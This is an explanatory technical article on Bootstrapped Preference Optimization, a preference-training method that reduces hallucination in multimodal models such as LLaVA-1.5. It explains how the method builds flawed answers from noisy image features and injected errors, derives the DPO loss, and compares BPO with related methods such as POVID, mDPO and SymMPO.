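# Bootstrapped Preference Optimization (BPO) for multimodal language models

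## Why do multimodal models describe things that are not in the image?

Bootstrapped Preference Optimization (BPO) is a training method meant to reduce hallucination in multimodal models, which are language models connected to an image encoder so that they can answer questions about pictures. A model hallucinates when its answer includes statements that the image does not support. Pi, Han and colleagues introduced BPO in March 2024 in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision that year. They collect pairs of answers to the same question about the same picture, one accurate and one flawed, and train the model to make the accurate answer more probable relative to the flawed one. The method is called "bootstrapped" because the flawed answers come from the model itself or from its language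 component.

Two other methods are abbreviated BPO. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the user's prompt and leaves the model unchanged. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains multimodal models on pairs of answers, as Bootstrapped Preference Optimization does, but its aim is safety, and it gets an extra flawed answer by withholding the image.

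### From picture to answer

Pi and colleagues tested BPO on LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model with versions of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its image encoder, CLIP, turns a 336-by-336-pixel image into a list of vectors. A small network, the connector, converts each one into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, receives the converted image vectors and the user's question as one sequence and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

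Liu, Li and colleagues introduced this design in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), where they trained the original LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the connector, using images with captions. In the second, they trained the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about images. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which follows the same plan with a two-layer connector, about 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second.

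Nothing in this architecture forces the language model to use the image. The model receives the image vectors as input along with the question and the words it has already written. If a word is very likely given the text alone, the model can produce it even when the image doesn't support it.

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a multimodal model describes a picture of a dog running across a grassy field. The model wrongly calls the dog red, which is an attribute hallucination, and adds several nonexistent dogs in the background, which is an object hallucination. Pi and colleagues also list count errors, such as mentioning four people when the picture shows three.

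### The language-prior hypothesis

Pi and colleagues suspect that a major cause is the difference in scale between the model's two stages of training. The language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, then from a modest number of images. They describe the result as a mixture of two distributions, one learned from text and the other from images paired with text. When the picture is of poor quality, or shows something the image training hardly covered, the text distribution dominates and the model produces whatever is common in its training text. This tendency is the language prior, which Pi and colleagues call "pretraining bias".

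Text pretraining does use far more compute than image training. The version of Vicuna in LLaVA-1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama 2, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports pretraining on 2 trillion tokens of text, which took 368,640 GPU-hours for the 13-billion-parameter model. Image training for LLaVA-1.5 took about 26 hours on eight GPUs of the same type, or about 208 GPU-hours, which makes the ratio nearly 1,800 to one. This ratio overstates the support for the hypothesis a little, because the 208 GPU-hours cover only the training that joins the language model to CLIP, which had already learned from a web-scale collection of images with captions.

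Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found more direct evidence than scale alone that the text distribution takes over. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, they gave multimodal models a picture of a black banana among other fruit and added noise to it step by step. As the picture degraded, the probability of the word "black" fell and the models favoured "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas in text.

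This is good evidence that the prior exists and influences the output when the image signal weakens, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, where the picture is clear and the model hallucinates anyway. Leng and colleagues also found that, with noisy pictures, models were more likely to invent objects that are frequent in MSCOCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, and objects that often appear there alongside something in the picture, such as those usually seen with a dining table. They traced this bias to the image training data, so text alone does not explain it. A model that adds a chair to a table may have learned to do so from text, from captioned photographs, or from both.

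### Present evidence and other causes

The hypothesis still appears in recent work. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Xu, Zhu and colleagues attribute hallucination mainly to excessive reliance on pretraining text. They cite Pi and colleagues for this but don't test it.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, did test something close to it. They built a benchmark, HalluScope, that puts four questions to a model about each of several thousand photographs:

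- whether an object that is present is there;
- whether an unrelated, absent object is there;
- whether a plausible but absent object is there, such as a baseball cap in a baseball scene where nobody wears one;
- a question that takes the plausible object for granted, such as what logo the batter's cap has.

A model that fails the first two questions has poor perception, but one that fails only the others has a different problem. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right about 95% of present objects and 91% of unrelated absent ones, so it was not answering "yes" to everything. It was right about only 55% of plausible absent objects, little better than chance, and it rejected the false assumption in only 6% of the loaded questions.

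Newer models do better, but unevenly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly for 82% of the plausible absent objects and rejected 65% of the false assumptions. InternVL3.5-8B was the best of the five models at confirming what was present, at nearly 99%, but scored only 65% on absent objects and 42% on false assumptions. Good recognition evidently does not prevent hallucination. All five are open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so these figures don't cover the largest commercial systems of 2026.

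This partly supports the language-prior hypothesis. Text does outweigh the image in current models, at least in small ones. But HalluScope results don't show whether a model learned that caps go with baseball from pretraining text or from captioned photographs, and the largest failures came from the wording of the question, which is not a pretraining statistic. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) give an older example of how wording causes such failures in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They asked the original LLaVA for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle in a picture where nobody was riding it. It answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with further training on good answers replied that the rider was a man.

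The wording of a request can also make a model ignore the picture and refuse when it should help. In their work on Blind Preference Optimization, Li and colleagues took ten unsafe requests that a multimodal model had handled correctly and swapped the pictures for harmless ones. For a request asking how to transport "these items" from the Mexican border, they replaced a picture of drugs with one of a suitcase. The pass rate fell by 50% because the model kept treating harmless requests as dangerous. Ten requests is a very small sample, but this is the same kind of failure, in which the model bases its answer on the text regardless of the picture.

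Low image resolution can also cause hallucination. When Liu and colleagues raised the input resolution of LLaVA-1.5 to 448 by 448 pixels, hallucination in detailed descriptions fell significantly. They attribute this to some training answers mentioning details too fine for the model to make out at lower resolution. Training on enough of those answers teaches the model to state details it cannot see. If that is right, part of the problem comes from the image training itself, and weakening the language prior will not recover the missing visual detail.

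### Old preference, new preference

Pi and colleagues build their method on a change of description. They compare the multimodal model to a blind person who, after a cornea transplant, still instinctively prefers to walk on tactile paving. The language prior, on this view, is an old preference left over from the years of text, and reliance on the image is a new preference that the model has yet to acquire. (The analogy assumes that the transplant worked. Where the encoder cannot resolve a detail, it didn't.)

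Here, a model "prefers" one answer to another if it assigns the first a higher probability. Developers had already worked out how to change such preferences to turn raw language models into assistants like ChatGPT. Describing hallucination as a preference lets developers apply the same methods to it.

The ordinary alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers. Trained on the black banana with the answer "black", the model learns to make "black" more probable. The probability of "yellow" drops as a side effect, but no example identifies "yellow" as the mistake to avoid. A preference pair can identify that mistake because it contains two answers to the same image and question, with the better one labeled the chosen response and the worse one the rejected response. Preference training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the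 rejected one. If the rejected response contains exactly the error that the language prior tends to produce, training pushes directly against the prior.

Everything then depends on where the pairs come from, and in early 2024 they were expensive.

### The remedies of early 2024

To train their model LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers to compare two answers to each of 10,000 image-based conversations and pick the one with fewer hallucinations. They used these judgments to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train the multimodal model to earn high scores. They found that the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, and they had to give it captions of the image as a reference. The comparisons cost $3,000, which Sun and colleagues call relatively cheap. Pi and colleagues see the human labelling as the obstacle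 to doing this at scale. They also object that the reinforcement-learning step is unstable and typically requires four models in memory at once.

*Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judges with GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time. The team collected 80,000 instructions, had four models from a pool of twelve answer each one, and used GPT-4V to rate every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating became the chosen response. The team then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. GPT-4V's ratings matched human annotators' preferences in 83% of 100 comparisons. Pi and colleagues again object that the method is hard to scale, because every new batch of answers requires another large round of calls to a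 commercial model.

Other researchers left the multimodal model unchanged and corrected its output. Woodpecker, a system by Yin and colleagues, checks a finished answer in five steps. GPT-3.5 picks out the main objects in the answer and writes questions about them. An object detector then counts the objects, and a separate question-answering model handles attributes such as colour and position. The system turns the results into a list of claims about the picture, and GPT-3.5 rewrites the answer to agree with the list. This can correct many errors, but Pi and colleagues point out that the reliance on outside tools makes the system inflexible and that the multimodal model itself does not improve.

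Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues proposed based on the banana experiment, needs no outside tools. For every word, the model makes two predictions, one from the clear picture and one from a noisy copy. In the standard setting, the method doubles each word's score under the clear picture and subtracts its score under the noisy one. This lowers "yellow" relative to "black", because "yellow" scores well under noise. The method also discards any word whose probability under the clear picture is less than a tenth of the top candidate's, because otherwise the subtraction could promote nonsense. No training is required, but Pi and colleagues object to the extra computation of predicting every word twice whenever the model is used. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding fails to mitigate object hallucinations.

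BPO uses noisy images, as Leng and colleagues do, but during training rather than when the model answers questions. The chosen responses are good answers already paired with images in public datasets. The model generates the rejected responses, either by answering from an image degraded with noise or by using its language component to alter details of the correct answer. Pi and colleagues therefore need no new human labels, and the trained model runs at its normal speed. They still rely partly on GPT-4V, which wrote the captions in one of the datasets, but others had already paid for those captions.

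## How does BPO make its wrong answers?

Pi and colleagues took BPO's chosen responses in nearly equal shares from three public datasets:

- 57,906 from ShareGPT-V, a set of detailed image captions that GPT-4V wrote;
- 55,445 from LLaVAR, a set of questions and answers about images that contain a lot of text;
- 54,359 from LLaVA-Instruct, the conversations about images that Liu and colleagues made for the original LLaVA.

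That comes to 167,710, but the released dataset is larger. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists about 188,000 entries, and *DA-DPO* (2026), a later training method that reuses the dataset, reports 180,000 pairs. The reason for the difference is unclear.

BPO bootstraps only the rejected responses. GPT-4V, a much stronger model than LLaVA-1.5, wrote about a third of the chosen ones, so a model trained with BPO could improve partly by learning to write like GPT-4V.

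In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple tested whether this kind of imitation matters. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, on sets of 5,000 pairs. GPT-4 made the rejected responses by adding hallucinations to the chosen ones. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers about pictures, the trained model scored 86.8 when GPT-4V had written the chosen responses and 88.6 when the weaker LLaVA-1.5 had written them. Training on the LLaVA-1.5 responses also gave a slightly higher score (87.5 against 86.8) on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. A method like BPO may therefore not need a stronger model to write its good answers, but it may still need one to choose them, since GPT-4V had ranked the LLaVA-1.5 answers in this test above several others.

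### Weakening the image

To get a rejected response by image-weakened prompting, Pi and colleagues run the picture through CLIP as usual, then add Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the resulting vectors. The model answers the original question using these noisy vectors. The idea came from visual contrastive decoding, which adds the noise to the picture itself.

They compare this to the forward process of diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to undo gradual noising. Each step of that process shrinks the data a little and adds a little noise. As *Pensieve* (2024) explains, one formula gives the result of any number of steps:

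$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original data (in BPO, the CLIP vectors), $x_t$ is the same data after $t$ steps, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as $t$ grows. If it is 0.25, for example, each value in the vectors becomes half its original size, plus about 0.87 times the noise.

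Pi and colleagues show the effect with a picture of a bear sitting on a horse. They ask the model to say in one word what is on the horse's back. As they add noise to the picture, the probability of "bear" falls, while the probabilities of "person", "man", "people" and "woman" rise and eventually overtake it. Like the black banana, the example shows that the model relies on a prior but not where it learned that prior, since people on horses are common in both text and photographs.

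They also have the model caption a photograph of a motorcycle at three levels of noise. At 100 and 300 steps of noise, the model describes little more than a motorcycle parked by a pink building. At 900 steps, it still mentions the motorcycle and a pink door, but it adds a couple of benches, a few birds and a person who may be watching.

Pi and colleagues don't state how many noise steps they used to create the dataset. This matters to anyone repeating the work, because with too little noise the model answers correctly, and with too much it gets no useful information from the image. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) uses 500 steps for its degraded images, but this is only a rough guide because it adds the noise to the picture itself, where the same number of steps can have a very different effect. According to *Pensieve*, a picture at step 999 is almost indistinguishable from pure noise,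 whereas Pi and colleagues' model could still identify a pink door at step 900.

Amirloo and colleagues found it hard to choose one noise level that suits every picture. They added noise to a photograph of a parking meter and asked a model for its main subject. At 300 steps of noise the model described a blurry photograph of a room with a doorway, and at 500 steps a digital or pixelated texture. Answers like these aren't much use as rejected responses, because the model would hardly ever give them for a clear picture. BPO may avoid some of this problem by adding noise after the encoder, since even its motorcycle caption at 900 steps doesn't mention blur.

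Their own solution was to hide most of the image vectors from the language model. With 98% hidden, the model called the parking meter a mailbox, and with 99% hidden it called it a fire hydrant, both believable mistakes. Training on answers from noisy pictures and training on answers from hidden vectors each raised the POPE score from 86.4 to almost 89. But on a hallucination test that GPT-4o scores out of 6, noisy pictures lowered the model's score from 2.75 to 2.48, while hidden vectors left it about level at 2.71. This is evidence against noisy pictures, though BPO's noisy vectors might have done better.

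### Injecting errors

For error injection, Pi and colleagues give the language component, Vicuna, a question and its correct answer without the image, and tell it to pretend that it can see the picture. Vicuna must change details, such as by adding objects or changing their attributes, but keep the result "common in reality". The prompt includes several worked examples.

The longest of these is about a wristwatch. The correct answer describes a round watch with a black leather strap, a silver-coloured case, a white dial with black Arabic numerals, and no visible hands. The altered answer describes a rectangular watch with a brown strap, a gold case, a black dial with white Roman numerals, and hands pointing towards three o'clock. The wording is otherwise almost unchanged.

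Errors like these are useful because LLaVA-1.5 might well make them, such as by writing that a black watch strap is brown. Training it to avoid errors it would hardly ever make would change very little. Both the correct and incorrect answers also read like reasonable descriptions of a watch, so in principle the model can only tell which is correct by using the picture. Pi and colleagues also want the rejected response to be clearly worse, because even human preferences are unreliable when two answers are about equally good.

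But the language prior would not produce every plausible error. Round watches are more common than rectangular ones, so changing "round" to "rectangular" moves the answer away from the prior. The invented hands fit the prior better, since most watches have visible hands. So does another example in the prompt, where a black apple becomes yellow. Elsewhere a dog becomes a cat, which is no more typical. One altered answer contradicts itself by describing a woman running towards a car on a street with no cars. Error injection therefore trains the model against many kinds of mistake, only some of which come from the prior.

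Amirloo and colleagues found that deliberate errors can work better than a model's ordinary weak answers. They took 5,000 pairs from the GPT-4V-rated dataset used to train Silkie, kept the chosen responses, and replaced each rejected response with a version of the chosen one that GPT-4 had corrupted. The hallucination score improved from 3.00 to 3.33 out of 6, and the LLaVA-Bench score rose from 83.1 to 86.7. But the score on MM-Vet, which tests broader knowledge and visual reasoning, fell from 43.2 to 38.0. This large drop suggests that training on inserted mistakes can weaken some of a model's other abilities.

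### Correct answers marked as wrong

A model that cannot see the picture properly may still answer correctly. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with rejected responses that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote while the image was completely masked. Asked the colour of a bear it cannot see, a model will tend to say brown. This is the kind of mistake the method needs if the picture shows a polar bear, but if the bear is brown, the answer is correct and the pair trains the model to avoid it.

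BPO only weakens the image, so its rejected responses probably contain more true statements than these. The 900-step motorcycle caption describes the motorcycle correctly, and a caption at 100 steps might contain no errors. Preference training lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including its true parts.

Error injection has a similar weakness. Vicuna isn't given the picture, so an object it adds may actually be there but missing from the correct answer. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to filter out low-quality pairs.

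Zhang and colleagues keep the doubtful pairs but limit their influence. Let $p$ be the probability, according to the model in training, that the response marked as chosen really is the better one. DPO's loss for the pair, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is $-\ln p$. Noise-Aware Preference Optimization replaces it with

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where $q$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss. At $q = 1$ it is simply $1-p$.

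The choice of $q$ matters most when the model gives the labelled preference a very low probability. At $p = 0.01$, the DPO loss has a slope of 100 (ignoring the sign), so a mislabelled pair has a large effect on training. The slope is 10 if $q = 0.5$ and only 1 if $q = 1$. A high $q$ reduces the effect of bad labels but slows learning, so Zhang and colleagues adjust it during training, using higher values for batches in which the model only weakly favours the chosen responses.

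The new loss had only a small effect on hallucination for pairs similar to BPO's. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on an existing preference dataset together with the answers from masked images. With ordinary DPO, 28.3% of the model's image descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 28.0% with the new loss. The new loss did better on a test of reliance on language priors (36.4 against 29.9) but worse on a related test of commonsense bias (40.4 against 44.7). Some pairs are certainly mislabelled, but these results don't suggest that they raise the hallucination rate much.

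### Telling the answers apart without the picture

The two responses in a BPO pair usually come from different sources. When GPT-4V wrote the chosen response, LLaVA-1.5 or Vicuna produced the rejected one. If GPT-4V's captions are longer or use certain phrases more often, the model can learn to favour length and those phrases without relying any more on the image.

Image-weakened prompting is more prone to this than error injection, as an example from Pi and colleagues shows. The correct caption describes a bear sitting on a brown horse, with trees and mountains behind. Given the weakened image, the model writes a new caption about a person riding a horse in a field, with perhaps a truck or tractor nearby. Error injection keeps the sentence structure but changes the bear to a person standing beside the horse, the brown horse to a black one, and the trees and mountains to a lake and flowers.

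Edited answers can still contain detectable signs of editing. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets, POVID, in which GPT-4V inserts mistakes into correct answers, and RLHF-V, in which people correct a model's mistakes. The edited answer is therefore the worse one in POVID and the better one in RLHF-V. A reward model trained on POVID picked the better answer in 99% of new POVID pairs but in only 24% of RLHF-V pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the better answer in 86% of new RLHF-V pairs and 12% of POVID pairs.

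Scores so far below chance are hard to explain if the reward models were checking answers against the picture. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to recognise which text was the original. BPO injects errors in much the same way as POVID, but with a weaker model doing the editing, so its pairs may well contain similar clues to which text is the original.

Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, measured how chosen and rejected responses differed in four earlier datasets, including POVID but not BPO. The responses differed in length by 15 to 27 tokens on average. Their edit distance, the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, averaged between 30 and 97. When Wadhawan and colleagues trained a model on POVID, it soon ranked nearly every pair correctly. They take this as a sign that it relied on length and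 style, although pairs with obvious factual errors could produce the same result.

Their alternative is a stricter form of error injection. GPT-4o receives the correct answer and the kind of detail to change, such as a colour or a count, and alters only the relevant words. For example, it changes "four" to "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image." This reduced the average difference in length to 3 tokens and the edit distance to 6. People checked 500 of the altered answers and found that 97% met the requirements.

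LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 64.8 to 76.2 on LLaVA-Bench after training on these pairs, compared with 70.1 for a version trained on POVID. It also improved from 12.7 to 14.5 on NaturalBench, which uses matched pairs of images and questions to test whether a model combines the two, but its POPE score fell from 85.9 to 85.4. Closely matched pairs seem to make a model better overall, but here they did not make it better at saying which objects are in a picture.

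Another way to remove differences between authors is to have one model write both responses. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B describes a picture and then inserts hallucinations into its own description. Because both responses are bootstrapped, the method needs no annotated answers, so the researchers could add unlabelled photographs and expand their dataset from about 23,000 examples to 130,000. The drawback is that training favours the original description, including any hallucinations it already contains.

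## What does the training objective teach the model?

BPO minimises the standard DPO loss with an image added to the input, though Pi and colleagues call it a variant of DPO. BPO's novelty is in its data, but what a model can learn from that data depends on the loss.

### From preferences to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response $y$ to a question $x$ about an image $m$ has a reward $r(m,x,y)$, a number that measures how good the response is. The probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

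$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(m,x,y_w) - r(m,x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

A model that simply maximised the reward would give the same top-scoring answer every time. The training goal therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(m,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

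Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of responses under the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives those under the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid m,x) = \frac{1}{Z(m,x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(m,x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

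The best model multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The normalising constant $Z(m,x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this constant in practice because it is a sum over every possible response.

DPO avoids the problem by solving this equation for the reward:

$$r(m,x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)} + \beta \ln Z(m,x)$$

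The next step is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses belong to the same image and question, so they share the same $Z$, which cancels in the subtraction. With the model in training in place of the ideal one, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid m,x)}\right)$$

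where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this loss for text models. It needs only the probabilities that two models give to two responses.

### A falling loss and a less likely answer

Each log-ratio in the loss measures how far a response's probability has moved since training began. At the start both log-ratios are 0, and the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.693.

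Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, and training moves the chosen response's log-ratio to −1 and the rejected response's to −21. The difference is 20, which $\beta$ scales down to 2, so the loss is $-\ln \sigma(2)$, or 0.127. This loss is low, even though the chosen response is only 37% as likely as it was before training. The loss would also be 0.127 if the chosen response's log-ratio had risen to +10 and the rejected response's had fallen to −10.

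A log-ratio of −21 means that the rejected response is less than a billionth as likely as before. In a 100-token response, this takes an average drop of only 19% in the probability of each token. If both the preferred and the rejected response become less likely, other responses must become more likely, since the probabilities add up to 1, but the loss does not control which ones.

Pi and colleagues plotted the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses during BPO training. The rejected responses became steadily less likely, while the chosen ones stayed roughly stable. When they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead, the annotated answers became steadily more likely. They take this to mean that BPO suppresses the language prior, whereas SFT leads the model to memorise the annotations and risks overfitting.

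The curves show that BPO mostly teaches the model what not to write, but not how the model identifies what to avoid. They would look the same whether the model had learned to detect the style of Vicuna's edits or to check each answer against the image.

### One picture or two

BPO computes the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses using the clean image, even when the rejected response came from a noisy one. This trains the model to avoid responding to a clear image as it would to a degraded one.

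*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui et al., 2024) introduced POVID a month before BPO appeared. POVID's two sources of rejected responses are nearly the same as BPO's. One is GPT-4V's edits of 17,000 correct answers from LLaVA-Instruct, and the other is the model itself, which is given noisy images to provoke errors. POVID produces the model's rejected responses during training. At each position in the correct answer, the model receives the noisy image and the correct words so far, and its most likely next word goes into the rejected response. Much of the rejected response is identical to the correct answer.

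In both BPO and POVID, the model learns to make a response generated from a noisy image less likely. BPO computes the probability of that response given the clear image, whereas POVID computes it given the noisy image. POVID's training therefore has to generalize from noisy images to clear ones, while BPO trains directly on clear images, the case that matters to users. However, a response generated from a noisy image may already be very unlikely given the clear one, which leaves BPO little to correct.

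Zhou and colleagues also tested the two sources separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Before this training, 66.8% of its image descriptions contained a hallucinated object. The figure fell to 50.4% with noisy images alone, 39.6% with inserted errors alone and 31.8% with both. Inserted errors reduced hallucination more than noisy images did, but they were written by GPT-4V, a much better editor than the Vicuna model that BPO uses.

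Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, kept the ordinary DPO loss and added a comparison in which only the picture changes:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w\mid m',x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m',x)}\right)$$

In mDPO, $m'$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original image $m$. Training should raise the probability of the chosen response more with the whole image than with the crop. A third term, the anchor, penalises the model when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start of training. The mDPO paper reports that this often happened with ordinary DPO, which is why the anchor was added.

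The new comparison has a mathematical flaw, which Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*. The constant $Z(m,x)$ depends on the image, so the constants for two different images don't cancel. The correct formula contains an extra term, $\beta \ln \big(Z(m,x)/Z(m',x)\big)$, that nobody can compute. Leaving it out amounts to assuming the two constants are equal. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, repeat the objection and argue that the missing term shifts the target by an arbitrary amount for every example. If the term is a fixed offset, though, omitting it changes how strongly each example pushes the model but not in which direction.

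The 2025 solution, SymMPO, pairs each image with the most similar other image in the dataset and gets a correct answer for both. Suppose one image shows a red kettle and the other a blue one. For the first image, "red" is the chosen response and "blue" the rejected one, and for the second the labels swap. Each comparison uses a single image, so the constant cancels again.

The swap also prevents a model that ignores the pictures from doing well, because any preference for "red" that helps with the first picture hurts at least as much with the second. Such a model's lowest possible loss is 0.693 per comparison, which it reaches by having no preference. BPO lacks this safeguard because each of its responses is either always chosen or always rejected.

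To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image-question pairs. Object HalBench measures how many detailed descriptions mention objects that aren't in the image. In MMHalBench, GPT-4 scores answers to 96 questions from 0 to 6. The AMBER test uses questions about objects, their attributes and their relations.

| Training | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | MMHalBench score | AMBER accuracy |
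|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 2.26 | 71.8% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 2.44 | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 2.71 | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 2.89 | 82.6% |

The missing constant does not seem to matter much in practice. On AMBER, mDPO scored more than 9 points higher than DPO even without the constant, and SymMPO added only 2 more. But plain DPO was best at avoiding hallucinations in long descriptions, which is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the captions used to build their training data missed fine details, but DPO learned from the same captions, so this does not by itself explain why it did better.

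### Can the model learn from text alone?

Wang and colleagues developed mDPO because of a surprising experiment. They trained two versions of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a multimodal model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 of the GPT-4V-rated pairs behind Silkie, one with the images and one without. The two versions got about the same MMHalBench score, and the one trained without images may have done slightly better. The researchers conclude that DPO can teach a model which kind of answer to prefer without teaching it to use the image.

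The loss allows this. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference for the chosen response into two parts:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi(y_l\mid m,x)} = \underbrace{\ln \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\ln \frac{\pi(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y_l\mid m,x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{image part}}$$

The text part is the preference the model would have without the image, and the image part is what the image adds. The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the two parts. In the worked example, the whole gap of 20 could come from the text part, and the loss would still be 0.127.

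The image comparison in mDPO helped a great deal on the Silkie pairs. Bunny's MMHalBench score rose from 2.11 to 2.28 with DPO and to 2.96 with mDPO, but only to 2.36 with mDPO when the image comparison was removed. The largest gain was on questions that make a false assumption about the picture, where the score rose from 0.83 to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved less. Its MMHalBench score went from 2.19 to 2.14 with DPO and to 2.39 with mDPO, while the share of its Object HalBench descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 54.7% to 49.0% with DPO and to 35.7% with mDPO.

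The experiment without images shows that text was enough for a small gain, but it doesn't show that DPO never uses the picture. DPO with images had improved Bunny by only 0.17 points out of 6, on a test of 96 questions, so there was little improvement to lose when the images were removed.

Wang and colleagues did not run the experiment on BPO's pairs, and the result may not carry over. The Silkie responses came from models of very different quality, so a reader could often pick the better one without the image. If Vicuna's edits leave few clues in the text, BPO's injected errors should make the model rely on the image more than the Silkie pairs do. BPO's pairs from noisy images are more like the Silkie pairs. Training on BPO's data with the images removed would show whether the result carries over, and would take little compute.

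Two papers from August 2026 still find the problem in models trained with DPO. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture with a helpful caption, then removed the caption. The models' preference for the correct response barely changed. This is only indirect evidence, because the picture remained and already contained most of what the caption described.

Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal representations of original images with those of copies that lacked the most important details. Across 200 samples, the two sets largely overlapped, both before and after DPO. To make the model more sensitive to missing details, they added an image comparison like the one in mDPO but chose the degraded image more carefully. They made 30 versions of each image, each with a random 9% hidden, and kept the one with the lowest CLIP similarity to the original.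 The final version of their loss has no reference model, so it no longer relies on the DPO derivation or its constant.

On Object HalBench, this version reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions containing hallucinations from 53.6% to 4.3%. The model also became more cautious, mentioning 46.7% of the annotated objects on AMBER, down from 51.0%.

The image comparison accounted for only a small part of the improvement. On MMHalBench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 54% to 36% with the full method, to 38% without the image comparison, and to 45% with the image comparison alone. Comparing two responses to the same picture can evidently reduce hallucination a lot when the pairs are good. The training pairs here came from an existing set of LLaVA-1.5's own answers, which a stronger open model had judged, and that may matter more than the image comparison.

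### Answers the model would never write

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the source of the answers matters most. It calls a response off-policy if the reference model would almost never produce it, and claims that DPO cannot teach a model to write such responses.

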